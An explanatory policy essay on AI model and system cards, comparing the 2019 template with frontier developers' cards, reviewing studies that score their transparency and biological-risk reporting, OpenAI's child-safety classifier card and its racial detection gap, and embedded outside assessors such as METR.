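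The original proposals had two aims besides reporting results by group. One was to disclose risks. The 2019 model card template already had a place for risks to health and safety, so testing whether a chatbot helps people make weapons is consistent with the original idea. The other aim was to make developers find things out before release. A system card without any results by group would still serve that aim if preparing it led a company to run a test it would otherwise have skipped.

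### What frontier cards leave out

Results for different groups of users have mostly disappeared from frontier cards. OpenAI broke down some of GPT-4o's scores by language, and Anthropic still runs a benchmark on stereotypes. But even Anthropic's long card for Fable 5.1 has no section on performance by group. Both companies describe their training data only in a few general phrases.

Limits on use have survived better, since developers publish lists of forbidden uses and SB 53 requires frontier developers to state intended uses and general restrictions. These rules mostly concern what the developer prohibits, and a ban on making weapons, for example, does not help a hospital decide whether to trust a model with X-rays. Developers following the 2019 template were also supposed to name tasks for which the model was unsuitable.

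Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, tried to measure such gaps automatically. They read the documentation for five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They designed a 100-point scoring scheme based on the EU AI Act's documentation requirements and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and applied it to 50 models. For each item, their software searched the web for relevant passages. Three language models separately labelled the coverage as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label decided the score. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

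Models from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent, while most providers fell below 60. Although the high scores seem to contradict the premise that frontier developers dropped the original contents, they depend heavily on how the scoring was weighted. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 of the 100 points to safety evaluations and critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Tests of fairness and bias were worth 3 of those 45 points. Out-of-scope uses were worth another 3 and the training dataset 7, so a developer that disclosed nothing on these three subjects could still score 87. In the same year, xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the Transparency Index, which uses different criteria.

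The weights also affect the list of the worst gaps. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 points for saying too little about deception, 124 for hallucinations and 116 for child safety. Each of these items was worth 4 points, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 on each. They could lose at most 150 on either fairness or out-of-scope uses, which made those gaps less likely to appear at the top of the list.

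In the Hugging Face sample, more than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65 percent mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60 percent mentioned bias or out-of-scope uses, often superficially. Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the cards they analysed, including 97 for usage information, so a reader comparing several models may have trouble finding information even when developers have disclosed it.

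The premise about missing contents therefore holds for results by group and for training data. It is weaker for limits on use.

### Whether outsiders can check the risk tests

A card about biological weapons could still serve the purpose of a model card if readers could learn how the developer tested the model and judge the result for themselves. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), an essay from the AI Research Center, assigns this purpose to a separate document, the evaluation report, which records the tests, methods, and results. Frontier developers usually include the evaluation report in the system card, so it is fair to ask whether that part is complete.

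McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for judging this. STREAM covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but not expert red-teaming or trials that measure how much a model helps people. The three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist, merged their drafts, and revised the result after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

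- how the test relates to a particular threat
- how its designers built and graded it
- how the testers drew out the model's abilities, which specialists call elicitation
- the model's scores and their uncertainty
- how people or other models performed on the same test
- how the developer interpreted the results

A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it, and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for a figure that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. Developers may leave out sensitive details if an independent organisation sees those details and vouches for them in the report.

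STREAM assesses only the reporting. A developer could earn full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test, because readers could tell from the description that the test was bad. McCaslin and colleagues also tried to prevent superficial compliance by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask what expertise a test's writers had instead of asking generally how the developers made the test.

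#### Three reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers, who had all helped to write STREAM, chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For most tests, two researchers scored the report separately, and then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

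They counted 23 criteria rather than 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Taken together, the three reports at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23, eight of them fully. No developer came close to those totals on any single test.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 that applied |
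| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

The criterion on human performance shows why such details matter. It requires developers to report how people scored on the test and describe any differences between the human and AI versions. A developer without human scores has to explain why and offer another comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, OpenAI and Anthropic met the main part of the criterion by reporting experts' scores. Google failed it because it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was now better than a virologist.

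Reed and colleagues added the missing human scores to Google's chart of six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. However, the virology comparison favors the model, because the experts had to identify every correct answer to a question, while the model only had to pick one. The criterion therefore also covers differences between the experts' and the model's versions of a test.

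The same difference in format hid an increase in a potentially dangerous ability from readers of OpenAI's report. In the easier format, o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59 percent, so o3 appeared no more capable. When SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later gave both models the harder version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so this was hardly an attempt to mislead.

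All three developers failed to satisfy the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The last omission is the most serious, because readers cannot tell whether a test could have stopped a release. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher rating. Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about Anthropic's biology ratings in November 2026.

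Three reports are a small sample, and the developers wrote them before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues had the overall impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, which supports the defence of the newer cards. Anthropic's September 2026 card, for instance, discloses that a change to its virology test reversed the ranking of two models.

Some of the information outsiders want may never be public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting biological evaluations puts high-level findings, public benchmark results and a study's limitations in a tier for everyone. It reserves in-depth methods and detailed analysis for trusted networks, and specific weaknesses and training data for private disclosure. This is reasonable, because a complete account of such an evaluation could help an attacker. But a company that followed these tiers strictly could satisfy parts of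 STREAM only by having someone else vouch for its work.

### Comparing scores between developers

Someone choosing between two models needs scores from the same test, run in the same way. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined how often public results allow such a comparison. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH comes from one set of problems in a family of mathematics tests, run and scored by one organisation. Another developer might publish a "MATH" score based on different problems.

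Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed people who produce or use test results. They give the number of interviews as 10 in the abstract and 12 in the main text. In June 2026 they presented an online tool that combines existing databases into one record per result and traces each result to the exact test, subset and scoring rule. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

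They found that:

- 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one setting that a tester would need to repeat the test, such as the form of the prompt
- where both a developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers 0.0 percent
- only one organisation had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the pairs of models and benchmarks
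- where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases

The figure for disagreement comes from a small part of the collection, which may be unrepresentative if organisations are more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result. A setting may also be blank because the software missed something the developer had published. The figures therefore measure how usable the public record is, not how secretive developers are. Even so, readers can seldom check a score against a second source, and when they can, the two often disagree.

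Reuel and colleagues fill in most fields automatically because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they had to complete by hand. Automation should help with comparison, but it cannot prompt a developer to think about a problem before release.

Risk tests do not replace the original contents for two groups of readers. A job applicant cannot learn from a weapons test whether the model ranks people like them unfairly, and a customer often cannot use published scores to compare rival products. The newer cards do disclose serious risks to people who never use the products, and the first model cards contained nothing comparable. Anthropic told the public that its model might help people with basic training make known biological weapons, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cybersecurity risk. But the gravity of these risks does not explain why developers dropped the old subjects,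 because a 200-page document has room for a table of error rates by group.

### OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse, announcing it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Websites can already recognise known images by comparing each upload with a database of digital fingerprints. A classifier estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse. Investigators use such tools to decide which reports to examine first and to reduce how much of this material they have to see.

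OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, using a name it had largely abandoned for its main products. The card's contents resemble those proposed in 2019. It covers the architecture, dataset composition, training, evaluation, demographic performance, intended uses and known limitations.

The classifier flagged about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups reported. Out of 1,000 such images from each group, it would miss about 387 of those tagged as showing Black children and between 97 and 155 from each of the other groups. An overall detection rate would not have shown this difference.

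In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Margaret Mitchell, who had led the 2019 proposal, wrote that OpenAI "deserves credit for making this disparity visible". They added that people should expect the company to investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement.

The gap in these figures would affect children in practice only if the test images resemble those that websites receive. OpenAI used estimates of age, race and sex, and American racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance. The company trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit. Tools trained on other collections, such as the British police database, may perform quite differently. Nobody can say whether OpenAI's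 classifier is worse than its rivals, because their makers have published no comparable cards.

A company that discloses a problem when others don't is at a disadvantage, because it is the only one with an embarrassing number. Rodriguez and colleagues named fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle to openness in this field. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* adds an economic explanation. Hundreds of general-purpose models compete for developers, who prefer a supplier that gives reliable information about performance. Websites looking for a child-safety classifier have had only a few to choose from, so they have had little power to demand the same information.

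The classifier suits the 2019 template much better than a chatbot does.

| Subject in the template | Child-safety classifier | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Flagging images that may show abuse | Almost anything a customer types |
| Correct answers | Past cases provide labelled images | Most requests have no agreed answer |
| Errors | Missed images and false alarms | Many kinds, from invented facts to unsafe advice |
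| Groups | Testers can tag the children in the images | Developers often don't know who is asking |
| Threshold | A website can accept more false alarms to miss fewer images | No single score to adjust |

A website's staff can also act on the results, for example by lowering the threshold or sending more borderline images to human reviewers. Chatbot users have no single figure that they can act on as directly.

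The poor fit justifies only some of the omissions from frontier cards. Chatbots perform many narrower tasks that developers could test by group, such as transcribing speech in different accents, describing photographs of people or ranking job applications. Companies know from their customers that such uses are common. OpenAI still reported an unflattering result by group in the classifier's card in 2026. This is some evidence that the company left such results out of its main cards because they fitted a general-purpose product badly, rather than because it had given up on reporting them.

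### What outside assessors add

A developer that writes its own card chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish. Testing or review by an outside organisation can reduce this problem, but readers need to know who the assessors were and what they were allowed to see.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting template for assessors, based on a review of 25 papers and interviews with 10 specialists. The template covers six subjects: the assessors' identity, the scope of the evaluation, the method, access and resources, the integrity of the process, and arrangements for review. It also requires assessors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

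Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each subject 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 0.86. Reports did best on scope (1.25) and method (1.15), and much worse on access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only three of the 20 covered matters such as how the organisation chose its assessors or whether they had conflicts of interest, and none stated when its findings would go out of date.

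The seven outside reports, from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, scored only slightly higher on average than the 13 from developers (about 0.98 versus about 0.80), and Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 scored highest of all. Like STREAM, this exercise measured what assessors reported, not how well they did the work. An assessor could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the report and giving a justification.

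In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed regular audits of frontier developers. They argued that better public documents could not be enough, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret. An auditor could examine those details and publish a conclusion, as accountants do for a company's finances. Audits would cover the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, which cards published at release usually miss.

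They described four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors have more access to confidential information and depend less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

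Brundage and colleagues also wanted audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. They worried that auditing could itself become a box-ticking exercise, which would be another form of decoupling. To prevent this, they proposed a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

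#### The terms for embedded assessors

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought outside assessors into their companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff members received access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto, though the company can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

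In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Some evaluators also commit to their own rules. SecureBio follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and its own principles on independence and transparency. It has published reports on its pre-release assessments, including one on GPT-5.5, separately from the developer's card.

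METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research by then. A card written by the developer cannot provide this kind of second judgement from people who have seen the confidential evidence. However, the review came nearly four months after the date it assessed, too late to affect decisions about those models.

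The public could not see most of the reasoning behind METR's wider findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say which findings depended on the missing material. Readers of an ordinary system card seldom learn that much about what is absent. But readers of the assessment still have to trust METR, which said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

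SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that this trust was misplaced because METR had too few staff, was not independent enough, and had no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

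METR's disagreement with Anthropic in November is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, but it does not address the point about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement. An embedded assessor can therefore make a card more credible but cannot hold back a release that the developer has decided on.

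### Evidence of decoupling or influence

The public record does not show whether developers write cards about decisions they have already made or let the work of preparing the cards influence those decisions, because either practice could produce a long card published on time.

Comparing a card with the company's internal records would give the clearest evidence of decoupling. The records might show that managers had decided to release a model before the test results arrived, or had judged it by criteria other than the published ones. The Midas Project's allegation about OpenAI's two frameworks is of the second kind, but nobody has yet established how OpenAI used them internally. Another sign would be a developer repeatedly finding flaws in its tests after high scores and never after low ones. Anthropic's decision to treat a high score on influence campaigns as inconclusive is only one case,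 and the flaws it named in the test were real.

Showing that writing a card changed a decision requires stronger evidence. Anthropic added safeguards because it thought its model might help people make weapons, but the tests would have shown this even if the company had never published a card. Fable 5's hidden safeguard is a better example, since Anthropic reversed its policy within days of outsiders reading about it. However, that reversal resulted from publication and came after release, while the 2019 proposals were also meant to work earlier, when the developer was still preparing the document.

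To show that writing a card changed its decisions before release, a company would need a dated record of its plans from before it began the card. The record might show that staff could not answer a question in the template, ran a new test to answer it, and then delayed the release or retrained the model. Embedded assessors are well placed to collect such records and could report how often plans changed without revealing commercial details.

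OpenAI's child-safety classifier is a test case that the public can follow. If a later card reports a much higher detection rate for images tagged as Black on the same test set, and OpenAI explains how it achieved this, measuring and publishing the gap probably helped. If the card for every new version reports a similar gap, OpenAI will have made the disclosure routine without fixing the problem.
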